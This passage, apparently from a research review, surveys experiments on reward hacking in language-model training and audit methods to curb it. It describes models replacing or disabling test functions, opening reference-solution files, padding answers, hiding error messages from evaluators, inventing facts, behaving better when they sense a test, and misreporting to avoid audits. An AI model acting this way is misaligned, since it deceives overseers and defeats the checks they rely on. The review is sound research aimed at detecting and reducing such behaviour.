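| Python exercises | Three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters | About 3 tests per exercise | About 105 further tests per exercise |

In the rule-learning task, a good answer might be "trains with a red car go east". A list of the eastbound trains also passes the weak check, but fails the strong check, which renames the trains. Helff and colleagues trained one copy of their model with the weak check as its reward and another with the strong check. For the copy trained on the weak check, a gap between its scores on the two checks opened midway through training and kept widening, while the other copy's gap stayed near zero. Since only the check differed, this is good evidence that the weak check's flaw caused the hacking. The experiment also shows that strengthening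 a check can take little computing, since renaming the trains does.

Helff and colleagues gave the same puzzles to finished models. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini produced no shortcuts at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and 84 at high effort. Across all models, 458 of 498 shortcuts came from the harder half of the puzzles. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which were not trained by reinforcement learning on automatic checks, produced none. This comparison is weaker evidence than the training experiment, because the models differ in many other ways.

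In Countdown-Code, only two of the eight models learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone. The other six got better at the real task, although the weak check would have rewarded them for hacking. Khalifa and colleagues then added a step before reinforcement learning, in which models imitated 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2 percent of these solutions were hacks, because the team followed the common practice of keeping every solution that passed the weak check. Qwen2.5-7B almost never hacked at the start of reinforcement learning, but by the end it hacked in 96 percent of its responses.

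Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same examples, still hardly ever hacked, and two smaller models' hacking rates stayed below 20 percent. In a separate experiment that always used 2,000 examples, hacking began earlier when 10 or 20 percent of them were hacks than when 5 percent were. The examples also affected how the models hacked. Qwen2.5-7B disabled the test after imitating o4-mini. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to hack on its own, instead changed the problem to fit an answer it could compute.

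Before training in the LeetCode setting, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09 percent of its responses. With 256 responses in each training step, that is about one attempt every four steps. By the end of training, Wong and colleagues found hacks in about 79 percent of its answers to evaluation problems. When they trained the model on the same problems without the loophole, the rate stayed at about zero.

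The scoring method helps explain how such a rare response can spread. On a hard problem, a hack may be the only one of 16 responses to pass. With the rewards that Li and colleagues use, it then scores 2.8 points above the group's average, compared with only 0.75 points if 12 of the 16 pass. Training therefore reinforces hacks most on problems that the model can't yet solve without hacking.

### When a flawed check did little harm

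The LeetCode and Countdown-Code environments contain a loophole that the researchers added or chose to leave open. Zhang studied a test set that people actually use for training. Its only flaw is that it is small, with about three tests per exercise, so some wrong programs pass every time.

Zhang trained one copy of each model on these tests and another on the larger set, for 400 steps. In the main model, the weak tests inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points. But on new exercises, the copy trained on the larger set scored only 0.2 points higher, with a 95 percent upper confidence limit of 0.75 points. Wrong programs that earned a reward were as common at the start of training as later, and doubling the length of training did not make them more common. In one of the other two models, they became rarer.

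Zhang also examined all 2,821 responses from the main model that passed the weak tests but failed the larger set. Weighted by how often each response occurred, about 48 percent had real errors. Some of the others failed because of faults in the larger set itself.

The result probably differs from LeetCode because each wrong program passed the check on only one exercise, while replacing the test function in LeetCode works on every problem, so every success reinforces the same habit. Zhang found no such habit. The largest group of errors contained 55 programs, all different, and the untrained models had already made the same mistakes. But these were small models on short tasks, and a larger model trained for longer might find a pattern in the gaps in the checks.

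EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports a similar result from another setting. Across many versions of reinforcement learning, models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for hacks. Together with the six models that did not hack in Countdown-Code, this suggests that models learn to exploit a flawed check only if they come across the hack during training and it works often enough to become a habit.

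### Environments with planted shortcuts

Researchers can't retrain most commercial models, but they can measure how often finished ones hack. This usually requires a person or another AI model to judge each response, and both make mistakes. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, avoided the need for a judge by planting shortcuts in text games and automatically recording when a model used one. A shortcut might be a flaw in the game's code or a file that contains the answer.

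Twelve models each played series of three games, and a series counted as hacked if the model used a shortcut in any game. The average share of series hacked ranged from 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. Rates varied widely between shortcuts. GPT-5.4 never opened the file with the answer but exploited flawed code in 28 percent of series. Seven of the 12 models never tampered with an opponent's instructions, although they could have.

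In a separate test with five models, hacking generally became more common as the games became harder. In another test, models had a memory of their earlier games, and those that hacked once almost always did so again. Their weights did not change between games, as they would have in training. They may simply have remembered where the answer was.

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied the method to 89 practical computing tasks. They placed a folder with the reference solution and the tests among each agent's files and recorded whether the agent opened them. They also varied the warning in the prompt.

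| Model | No warning | General warning against unintended solutions | Told not to open solution or test files | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

A general warning cut hacking by about half for four of the five models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate appeared to increase, but this could be chance because each model attempted each task only once. A trainer who doesn't know about a loophole can give only a general warning, so the higher hacking rates under that warning are more relevant to unknown flaws than the near-zero rates under specific prohibitions.

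The rates without a warning are harder to interpret, because an agent that read the files may not have been cheating. A notice in the folder described what the files were for but did not forbid agents to read them, and opening nearby files is normal in computing work. In one case, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. The method also misses any hack that does not involve the folder, so it could understate how often the models cheat.

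The same model can look honest or dishonest depending on the test. Roth and colleagues also ran four of these models on two other benchmarks. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions so that a model can pass only by breaking the instructions, the models hacked 78 to 100 percent of the tasks. On EvilGenie, they hacked at most 2 percent. GLM-5.2 hacked most often of the four when it had the folder, and least often on ImpossibleBench. Readers can therefore learn little about a model's behaviour from a single rate without a description of the environment.

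### Rates in the newest models

The newest independent comparison comes from Gray Swan, an AI safety company that launched a public tracker in December 2026. Its reward hacking test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Gray Swan defines reward hacking broadly enough to include a scenario in which an agent that had to free up storage deleted a file another team was using.

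Developers also report large improvements. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model will exceed its authority when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. A later note in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

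*Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for programming problems that, like those in ImpossibleBench, had no honest way to pass. Mythos Preview hacked 37.5 percent of them, or 20.0 percent when the prompt discouraged hacking. The older Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 45.0 percent, or 37.5 percent when discouraged.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, cheated about 10 percent of the time on average on a benchmark from the testing firm Goodhart Labs. The next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated about 30 percent of the time. Fable 5.2 hardly cheated at all in most of the benchmark's environments.

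This honesty may depend partly on the model recognising that it is being tested. In one environment where Fable 5.2 cheated, its cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent when peralice added a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same sentence, the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57 to 53 percent. Fable 5.2 also exploited a flawed task from an ordinary programming benchmark. The evidence is tentative because peralice did the work in a couple of days and chose the comparison that seemed most likely to show an effect. The added sentence may also have worked as a hint to behave well.

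The same concern applies to a related model, Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that in 43 percent of the audit transcripts in Anthropic's own assessment, awareness of being tested appeared to influence something the model did. Anthropic did not report whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. If the model usually behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, test results will understate how often it hacks in real use.

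Records of real use avoid some of this problem but cover very different work. In a September 2026 report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it found problem behaviour, including disabled checks, in fewer than 0.01 percent of the responses it monitored. Most everyday requests offer nothing to hack, so this figure can't be compared with rates from environments full of shortcuts. It also leaves out anything the monitoring missed.

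Flaws may remain in training even though some new models have low rates of reward hacking. In a September 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to repair or remove training environments that reward misaligned behaviour.

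## Which audits reduced reward hacking in training experiments?

A trainer who can't find and repair every flaw in a weak check can still run the strong check on some of the responses that the weak check accepts. Li and colleagues tested such audits in the most detail, using the LeetCode and Countdown-Code settings. Whether the audits worked depended on which responses the researchers checked and what reward they gave a caught hack.

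### How group-relative training scores a response

Li and colleagues trained their models with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method for language models. An older method trains a second network to estimate how well a response should score. GRPO instead compares each response with others to the same prompt (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*).

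The simplest version weights each response in training by its reward minus the group's average reward. The usual version divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

When four of 16 LeetCode responses earn 3.5 points and the rest earn 0.5, the standard deviation is 1.34. Each pass is 2.25 points above the average, so it gets a push of 1.68, and each failure gets −0.56. In general, if k of K responses pass, the push on each pass is

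√[(K − 1)(K − k) / (Kk)]

The number of points for a pass cancels out, so the push depends only on how many responses pass. With 16 responses, the push is 3.75 if one passes, 1.68 if four pass and 0.56 if twelve pass. A hack that is the only pass therefore gets almost seven times the push of a hack among twelve passes, compared with almost four times without dividing by the standard deviation.

### Which responses to check first

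Each LeetCode training step covers 16 problems, with one group of responses per problem. Li and colleagues' targeted design sorts the groups by how many responses the weak check accepted. The trainer runs the strong check on every accepted response in the group with the fewest, then moves to the next group, and stops after checking a fixed share of all accepted responses. If the next group has more accepted responses than the trainer has checks left, the trainer checks that group with a probability that keeps the average number of checks on target.

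Each check reverses more of the push on hacks if the trainer starts with the groups that have the fewest accepted responses. Suppose one group has four accepted responses, another has twelve, and all of them are hacks. The total push on hacks is about 6.7 in both groups (4 × 1.68 and 12 × 0.56), but the trainer can reverse it with four checks in the first group and needs twelve in the second.

Groups with few passes also tend to come from problems that are hard for the model, where a pass is more likely to be a hack. In the first five steps of the LeetCode runs, 55 to 63 percent of the targeted checks found a hack, compared with 44 to 46 percent when the trainer took the groups in random order.

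### What a caught hack should earn

Treating a caught hack as a failure, the obvious response, gives it 0.5 points. If a group consists of four caught hacks and twelve failures, all 16 responses then have the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the group, while training still reinforces the hacks that nobody checked.

Li and colleagues instead set the penalty as far below the failure reward as a pass is above it. In LeetCode, this makes the penalty −2.5 points. In the same group, the average reward falls to −0.25, and each hack gets a push of −1.68 instead of the +1.68 it would have had without the audit.

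### Results in LeetCode and Countdown-Code

The LeetCode runs started from a copy of Qwen3-4B that had trained for 80 steps without audits. By then, 24 percent of its responses were hacks. Li and colleagues trained it for 40 more steps with an audit budget of 33 percent of accepted responses and a penalty of −2.5. They ran each audit design three times with different random seeds.

| Accepted responses that the trainer checked | Hacks in the last 10 steps | Strong checks used |
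|---|---|---|
| None (one run) | 53% | 0 |
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | 0.0–0.2% | 1,314–1,385 |
| Whole groups in random order | 36–52% | 2,451–2,714 |
| Single responses at random | 46–56% | About 2,650 on average |

The targeted audits brought hacking close to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. They also used about half as many checks as the random audits under the same budget rule, because the budget was a share of accepted responses and fewer responses were accepted once hacking fell.

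On new problems, the models trained with targeted audits hacked in at most 0.3 percent of their responses, compared with 49 to 62 percent for those trained with random group audits. The two sets of models solved about the same number of problems. The randomly audited models had learned to replace the test function whether or not their program worked, and did so in 84 to 95 percent of responses late in training. When the program also works, the response passes the strong check and earns full reward, which reinforces replacing the test function.

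The count of hacks can therefore understate how often models replace the test function. On the easiest third of a larger set of new problems, the randomly audited models replaced it in 98.6 percent of responses, but only 1.9 percent counted as hacks because the programs were nearly always right. On the hardest third, they replaced it in 94.0 percent of responses, and 31.8 percent counted as hacks.

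The result was similar in Countdown-Code, the arithmetic game from Khalifa and colleagues, with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, and an audit budget of 28 percent. In one run of each method, hacks made up 0.1 percent of responses late in training with targeted audits and 50 percent with random group audits. Hacking did displace honest work here, as the randomly audited model's success rate on new problems was 5.3 percentage points lower.

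Targeting the checks did little to reduce hacking without the penalty. In single LeetCode runs, Li and colleagues at each step checked the eight groups with the fewest passes and gave caught hacks the failure reward. Hacking ended at 46 percent, no better than the 42 percent from checking eight random groups. With the penalty of −2.5, checking the eight lowest groups reduced hacking to 0.04 percent.

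Even checking every accepted response did not reliably remove hacking if a caught hack only earned the failure reward. Three such runs ended with hacks in 1, 8 and 21 percent of responses, while three runs with the penalty ended with none. Hacking probably persisted without the penalty partly because correct programs that also replaced the test function kept earning full reward, and the failure reward was too mild to offset this.

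### How often random audits would have to happen

The condition for profitable misreporting offers a rough benchmark for the random audits. The following calculation is the author's own and does not come from Li and colleagues. Suppose that the model cannot solve a problem, so that it can only hack or fail, and that the trainer checks a share π of accepted responses at random. In LeetCode, a hack then earns an average of

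3.5(1 − π) − 2.5π = 3.5 − 6π

points, while a failure earns 0.5. Hacking pays better unless π is above one half. The threshold is the same in Countdown-Code, where a pass earns 1.2, a failure 0.2 and a caught hack −0.8.

The experiments used audit rates of 33 percent in LeetCode and 28 percent in Countdown-Code. At those rates, a hack still earned an average of 1.52 points in LeetCode and 0.64 in Countdown-Code, about three times the reward for failing. If the model could solve a LeetCode problem honestly 40 percent of the time, an honest attempt would earn an average of 1.7 points, and an audit rate of 30 percent would be enough to bring the average reward for hacking down to the same level. But models are mostly tempted to hack problems that they seldom solve honestly.

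By the same arithmetic, a penalty of −11.5 should deter hacking at any audit rate above 20 percent. Li and colleagues tried that penalty in LeetCode with random checks of 40 percent of the groups, and hacking persisted in both runs. Raw rewards predict this poorly because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the size of both penalties and rewards. In a checked group of four hacks and twelve failures, each hack gets a normalized reward of −1.68 whether the penalty is −0.25, −2.5 or −11.5. In a similar unchecked group, each hack gets +1.68. For groups like these, random checks therefore have to cover more than half of the groups to deter hacking, however large the penalty.

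Penalty size matters more when a group also contains correct responses, or when the trainer checks only some of the responses in a group. Random checks of single responses suppressed hacking in one run but left it at 14 percent in another with the same penalty and audit rate.

The targeted design avoids the one-half threshold because it checks every accepted response in the groups where training reinforces hacks most strongly, and checks nothing else. In one run, a penalty of only −0.25 suppressed hacking with this design.

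### When targeted audits failed

Checking 20 percent of accepted responses was enough in both LeetCode runs that used that rate, but when only 10 percent were checked, hacking ended at 40 and 45 percent. Raising the penalty to −11.5 while still checking 10 percent only delayed the hacking, which fell to 2 percent midway through the run but was back at 10 percent by the end and reached 45 percent within ten steps of further training. Multiplying the change in the checked groups' pushes by 3.1 after the division by the standard deviation did work, and it left hacks in 0.04 percent of responses.

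Targeted audits also seem to work less well when they start late. When Li and colleagues began them after 120 steps of unaudited training instead of 80, with a budget of 20 percent, hacking was still at 31 percent late in the run. By then many hacks had probably spread to groups where most responses passed, which targeted audits check last. They saw this spread in the runs that gave caught hacks only the failure reward, where the share of hacks in groups with at least 12 passes rose from about half to over 80 percent.

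A trainer can partly predict such failures. Li and colleagues took the model's responses to about 1,000 prompts at the start of a run and added up how strongly a given audit design would push the model toward or away from the hacks. They predicted that hacking would end below 2 percent if the total was negative and at 10 percent or more if it was positive. This was right for 33 of 39 runs. They had recorded 16 of the predictions in advance, and 13 of those were right, while the other three runs ended between 2 and 10 percent.

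The prediction requires strong checks on the whole sample. It also can't be used to rank designs, because one rule made the total push on hacks more negative than the targeted design did but ended with more hacking, 48 percent compared with 31 percent.

### Making each caught hack count for several

Inverse-probability weighting applies the logic of extrapolation to single responses. If a trainer checks 28 percent of accepted responses at random, each caught hack stands for about 3.6 hacks, so the trainer makes its penalty 3.6 times as large. In Countdown-Code, a full audit would lower a hack's reward by 2 points, from 1.2 to −0.8. With weighting, a caught hack loses 2/0.28, or 7.14 points, and ends at −5.94. Over all hacks, caught and uncaught, the average is

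0.72 × 1.2 − 0.28 × 5.94 = −0.8

which is what a full audit would give.

Dividing by the standard deviation upsets this balance. If a group of eight responses has four hacks and four failures, and the trainer catches one hack, the caught hack gets a push of −2.42. But its large penalty lowers the group's average so much that the three uncaught hacks get +0.59 each. Li and colleagues therefore left out the division when they used this method. Hacking ended below 1 percent in all three runs, compared with 19 percent in a run that kept the division.

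On new problems, models trained with this method were 6 to 12 percentage points less accurate than those trained with targeted audits, at about the same number of checks. Part of the gap came from answers that ran past the length limit, but among finished answers it was still 4.5 to 5.9 points. Leaving out the division does not explain the gap, because targeted audits did even better in training without the division.

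Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman, whose work Li and colleagues describe, correct the pushes instead of the rewards. Suppose a full audit would change a hack's push from +1.68 to −1.68, and the trainer audits each group with a probability of one third. Without an audit, the push stays at +1.68. With an audit, the trainer triples the change of −3.36 and adds it to the original push, which gives about −8.4. The average push is again −1.68, and this time it stays correct even with the division by the standard deviation.

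Sakib and colleagues tested the correction on a fixed set of recorded attempts by coding agents, without training a model on it. Li and colleagues used it in training, and the final hacking rate was between 0.1 and 3.4 percent across three LeetCode runs and three Countdown-Code runs. But in Countdown-Code, accuracy on new problems was 8 to 11.5 percentage points lower than with targeted audits.

The likely cause is noise, since a push that jumps between +1.68 and −8.4 gives the right average only over many updates. Li and colleagues checked this in Countdown-Code by running full audits, which produce the update that the correction should match on average. Accuracy stayed within about two points of the targeted design's, so the update itself was not the problem.

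How the trainer allocated the audits also contributed. Sakib and colleagues recommend auditing groups with more passes, because this makes the estimate less noisy on recorded attempts. Li and colleagues instead gave groups with few passes a higher chance of an audit, and recovered 6.8 points of accuracy in one run. Training in that run used 1,498 strong checks, but choosing the audit probabilities had taken another 5,250.

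Better targeting could still greatly reduce the number of checks needed. An idealised rule that used the true labels to choose which groups to audit matched the targeted design with 648 checks instead of 1,403. Trainers don't have those labels in advance, but the comparison shows how many checks they could avoid by guessing well which groups to audit.

### Correcting the direction of training

Moya and colleagues keep the rewards unchanged and add a correction to the update. The vector g is the direction in which a small change to the model's internal numbers raises the acceptance rate p fastest, and h is the direction that raises the probability of hacks, p_H, fastest. The trainer estimates h from audited hacks, using inverse-probability weights if the audit covers only some responses.

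Moving the model directly against h can also make correct responses less likely, because hacks and correct responses depend on the same internal numbers. The projected audit correction therefore moves the model against only one part of h,

h − (g · h / ‖g‖²) g

which is at right angles to g. A small step against this part leaves the acceptance rate unchanged. Since accepted responses are either correct or hacks, whatever the step takes from hacks it adds to correct responses.

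Moya and colleagues proved that hacks decline if the audits cover all of them and the correction is stronger than the pressure towards hacking. They tested the method on the digit-replacement task, where ordinary training reduced the model's share of correct answers from 30.5 percent to 2.2 percent. The table shows the average share of correct answers to new prompts after training, over five runs.

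| Share of accepted responses audited | Projected correction | Correction without projection |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 95.2% | 96.1% |
| 50% | 93.9% | 97.2% |
| 100% | 97.2% | 98.4% |

Auditing a quarter of accepted responses worked almost as well as auditing all of them, and took 72 audits per run instead of 293. The projection sped up learning but did not improve the end result. With full audits, after five of the 20 rounds, the model got 85 percent of answers right with the projection and 66 percent without it.

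The method did much worse in Countdown-Code. The original version ruined the model within one step, so Li and colleagues adapted it to their optimizer. In one run of each, hacking ended at 65 percent with the projection and 15 percent without it. The weak check's reward reinforces hacks at every step, and the projection removes the part of the correction that would oppose that reward. This result doesn't refute Moya and colleagues' proof, because Li and colleagues had to alter the method, but it suggests that success on the digit task is a poor guide to success on larger tasks.

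### Auditing the check before training

A trainer can also audit the weak check itself, before there are any responses. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* for a task in which a model explains why a computer system's access rules allowed or blocked a request. The explanation should name the features of the request that decided the outcome. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features matter. The true score rewards an explanation for naming those features and penalizes it for naming others.

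The team built seven kinds of flawed check and tried them on prepared explanations whose true scores were known. For each check, they measured the selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations. They also recorded whether it scored explanations too high on average (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic). Then they trained a model with 4 billion parameters on each check for 150 steps. The model's true score before training was 0.731.

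| What the training check rewarded | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the right features | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Naming enough features to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Stating the right decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| The right features, with random errors on 15% of features | 0.143 | 0.678 and 0.648 |

The check that tested only whether an explanation named enough features to settle the decision gave scores that were too high, and the model learned to exploit it by naming unnecessary features. Late in training, one explanation named eight features when three settled the decision. If the eight included all three, the explanation fully passed the check, but its true score was only about 0.55. In one run, the final average score was 0.940 on the check, while the true average was 0.667.

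The check on the decision alone failed differently. The model nearly always stated the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 steps all responses in a group got the same reward, which provided no training signal.

Across the first set of runs, Arunkumar and colleagues found that the damage, meaning the true score lost compared with training on the exact check, was roughly

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with any push

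with β equal to 1.81 for optimistic checks and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the same amount of misranking, optimistic checks thus did 2.3 times as much damage. The explanation is plausible: a check that accepts bad work gives the model something to exploit, while one that rejects good work mostly wastes training.

The size of this difference is uncertain. When the team repeated the experiment with other software and a second model, the check that led to padding did harm in all ten runs, but the damage was 0.02 to 0.10 instead of about 0.22. Optimistic checks again did more damage for the same misranking, but the ratio could be from 1 to 10.5. Pessimistic checks could also do harm. The random errors in the table made the check pessimistic, and it did about as much damage as the check that led to padding.

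Those errors were more severe than they appear from the 15 percent rate, because an explanation involves ten features and about 80 percent of explanations had at least one error. Milder random errors do less harm. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports on a model with about 1 billion parameters, trained on school mathematics. When a random 10 percent of the check's verdicts were reversed, the model kept 91 percent of its possible gain in one run and all of it in another. Rewarding only the answer's format raised accuracy just a third as much as the exact check did, although 97 percent of answers ended up in the right format.

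Auditing the check takes little work only if the trainer can get examples with known true scores. In the access-rule task, a program supplies them. For most tasks, a person or a strong check would have to label the examples, and the trainer would find only the flaws that those examples expose.

### Small models and a reliable strong check

All these experiments used models with at most about 4 billion parameters, on tasks where a program can check whether an answer is right. Li and colleagues followed most runs for only 40 steps after hacking had appeared, so they don't know whether it would return in longer training. Larger models might also find several hacks, some in groups that the targeted design checks last.

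The strong check also took few resources to run and was almost always right. This let Li and colleagues measure every hack, but it meant their experiment left out the main difficulty a trainer would face in practice, which is the lack of such a check. If the strong check misses some kinds of hack, penalising the hacks it catches pushes the model towards the kinds it misses. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that realistic, fallible monitors suppressed hacking less well than simulated monitors of similar accuracy. The simulated monitors made random errors, so the model had no pattern to learn.

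## How far do the findings from health care apply to training AI agents?

Studies of payment based on coded records show how people and firms respond when they write the records that determine their pay. They give no direct evidence of how a language model learns. They can suggest what a trainer should look for, but only training experiments can show whether the same behavior occurs in AI agents.

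### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Economists call a contract complete if it sets the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare reward functions to real contracts, which are nearly always incomplete because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and courts can't verify some of the facts that matter. Medicare likewise sometimes can't verify whether an infection began before or after the admission order. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that trainers should expect faulty rewards to be routine.

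Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that when a job has several parts, a strong reward for the part that is easy to measure draws effort away from the rest. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get more test preparation and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. Similarly, a stronger reward for passing tests could make an agent's code worse in ways the tests do not cover.

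*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* applies this result to AI training. It assumes that an agent has limited effort and that the trainer evaluates only some of the qualities that matter, and proves that the agent will put too little effort into the others. It also argues that the problem gets worse as agents receive more tools, because tools can interact. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so a trainer who doubles the number of checks when the number of tools doubles will cover a smaller share of the possible interactions.

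The proof is less alarming than it may sound, because it compares the agent with an ideal one and so also holds when training improves the agent's work. In Countdown-Code, six of eight models got better at the real task even though they could edit the test file. A single test of the final result can also cover many pairs of tools.

A more important difference between providers and AI agents is that providers have reasons outside the contract to avoid causing harm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker who is paid for each box carried across a room. A vase appears in the worker's path, and the contract does not mention vases. The worker walks around it, because breaking it could lead to a bill, dismissal, a bad reputation or guilt. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has none of these reasons to avoid the vase.

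The health studies measure how payment affects nurses and doctors, whom the law, their profession and their conscience already restrain. An AI agent may lack these restraints, so low rates of cheating in hospitals are weak evidence that it would resist gaming a similar reward.

### Feedback on work that the evaluator sees only in part

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a trainer whose position is closer to a payer's. The trainer uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare an AI system's attempts, and training then rewards what they prefer. These people see only part of each attempt, much as a payer sees only the claim.

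In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can hide any error messages from the evaluator. Suppose that a visible failure is worth −4 to the evaluator, a hidden failure −6 because it is harder to repair, and no attempt 0. An evaluator who sees no message cannot tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. If the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure at 10 percent, silence scores −0.6, which is better than the −4 for a visible failure. Training then favours hiding errors, although this makes failures worse. The agent would have a reason to leave errors visible only if the evaluator put the chance above two thirds.

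Lang and colleagues prove that when such feedback produces a policy worse than the best one, that policy has at least one of two faults. It may lead evaluators to overestimate its work more than they would the best policy's, or it may sacrifice performance to keep them from underestimating its work. Hospitals do something like the second when they spend money on documentation so that auditors will accept justified admissions.

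A trainer who knows exactly what evaluators see and believe can sometimes work out what they want. Similarly, a payer could correct infection counts if it knew what share of ward infections each hospital relabelled. But in the software example this knowledge is not enough. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so the trainer can learn only an average value for the two kinds of success from the evaluators' comparisons. In four small simulations, accounting for what the evaluator could not see led to the best policy in three, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of those three to luck.

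*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) later found similar behaviour in trained language models. The experiment used small reward models, which are AI models that score responses, as the weak check and two larger reward models as the strong check. Depending on which model was trained and which weak check was used, 41 to 66 percent of the gain in reward did not appear in the strong check's scores.

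Neither weak check could verify facts. One gave high scores to confident details, and models trained on it invented details about nonexistent books, laws and towns in 97 to 100 percent of test questions. The other gave high scores to answers that appeared diligent, and models trained on it left 67 to 98 percent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

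### Deterrence and reinforcement

A hospital can change its behaviour before it is audited, and most of the savings Shi found came from admissions that hospitals decided not to make. An AI agent in training, however, changes only through the scores it receives. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply Becker's theory of crime to AI training without assuming that the model consciously weighs rewards. They define an incentive as a training signal that makes a behaviour more likely.

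This difference affects what a penalty does. Suppose auditors catch one false code in 50 and fine the hospital 50 units for it. The hospital can work out that each false code costs it one unit on average, the same as if auditors caught one in five and the fine were 5 units. In training, the model gets 49 rewards for hacking and one very large penalty, and each of them changes the model when it arrives.

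Wang and colleagues tested whether audits with the same average fine had the same effect. An audited response received the strong check's score instead of the weak check's. If the weak check had overrated the response by more than a set tolerance, a fine was also subtracted for each unit above that tolerance. Two other AI models then compared the final model's answers with the starting model's.

| Responses audited | Fine per unit | Comparisons that the final model won |
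|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% |
| 2% at random | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% at random | None | 68.0% |
| 5% at random | 20 | About 71% |
| 20% at random | 5 | 71.4% |
| About 8%, targeted | 20 | 73.1% |

Among the random audits with a fine, each tenfold increase in frequency raised the share of wins by 3.9 percentage points (95 percent interval 1.6 to 6.5). The rare, severe audits reduced inflation but hardly improved the answers. The share of the reward gain that the strong check did not support fell from 41 to 20 percent.

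People with experience of the courts also say that punishment deters better when it is certain than when it is severe, but the reason is probably different in training. Wang and colleagues attribute part of their result to noise. The strongest downward push on a single response was 28.7 with rare audits and 7.5 with frequent ones, so a few fined responses dominated each update when audits were rare.

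The usual version of GRPO limits how far a penalty can push a response down. Li and colleagues show that the limit is 3.75 in a group of 16 responses.

Fines also have a moral and legal meaning for people. The students in the birth-weight experiment may have taken a fine as a sign that false reporting was wrong. A reward of −2.5 has no such meaning for a policy, and affects it only through the comparison with other rewards. Words in a prompt might convey one, because language models learn from human writing about rules and cheating. This could be one reason a general warning roughly halved hacking for four of the five models that Roth and colleagues tested on computing tasks.

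### When a model reasons about the audit

A model that reads about an audit can react to it before being caught. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to report, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much each part of a question had influenced their answer. An auditor can check the report for one part by replacing that part three times and counting how often the answer changes. The model's penalty is the square of the difference between its report and the share of replacements that changed the answer.

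Suppose that replacing one part changes the answer half the time, so the honest report is 0.5. If the auditor checks that part with three trials, the measurement is noisy, and a report of 0.5 receives an average penalty of 0.083. A report of 0 receives an average penalty of 0.333. But if the auditor checks only the parts that the model reports as important, the model can avoid both the audit and the penalty by reporting 0. If the chance of an audit does not depend on the report, the honest report has the lower average penalty.

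Zhang and colleagues had five commercial models choose from a list of possible reports. When the list showed the expected payoff of each report, the models overwhelmingly hid influences under the first audit rule and told the truth under the second. When the models saw only a description of the rule, their choices changed much less between the two rules. They could follow a stated incentive to avoid audits more easily than they could work out the incentive from the rule. Stronger models may be better at working it out.

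The same problem arises in Kuhn and Siciliani's theory, because a payer that audits high reported activity gives hospitals a reason to report less. Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to assign a small share of audits regardless of the report. In their simulation of a perfectly rational agent, reserving 10 percent of audits this way restored truthful reporting for about 98 percent of items.

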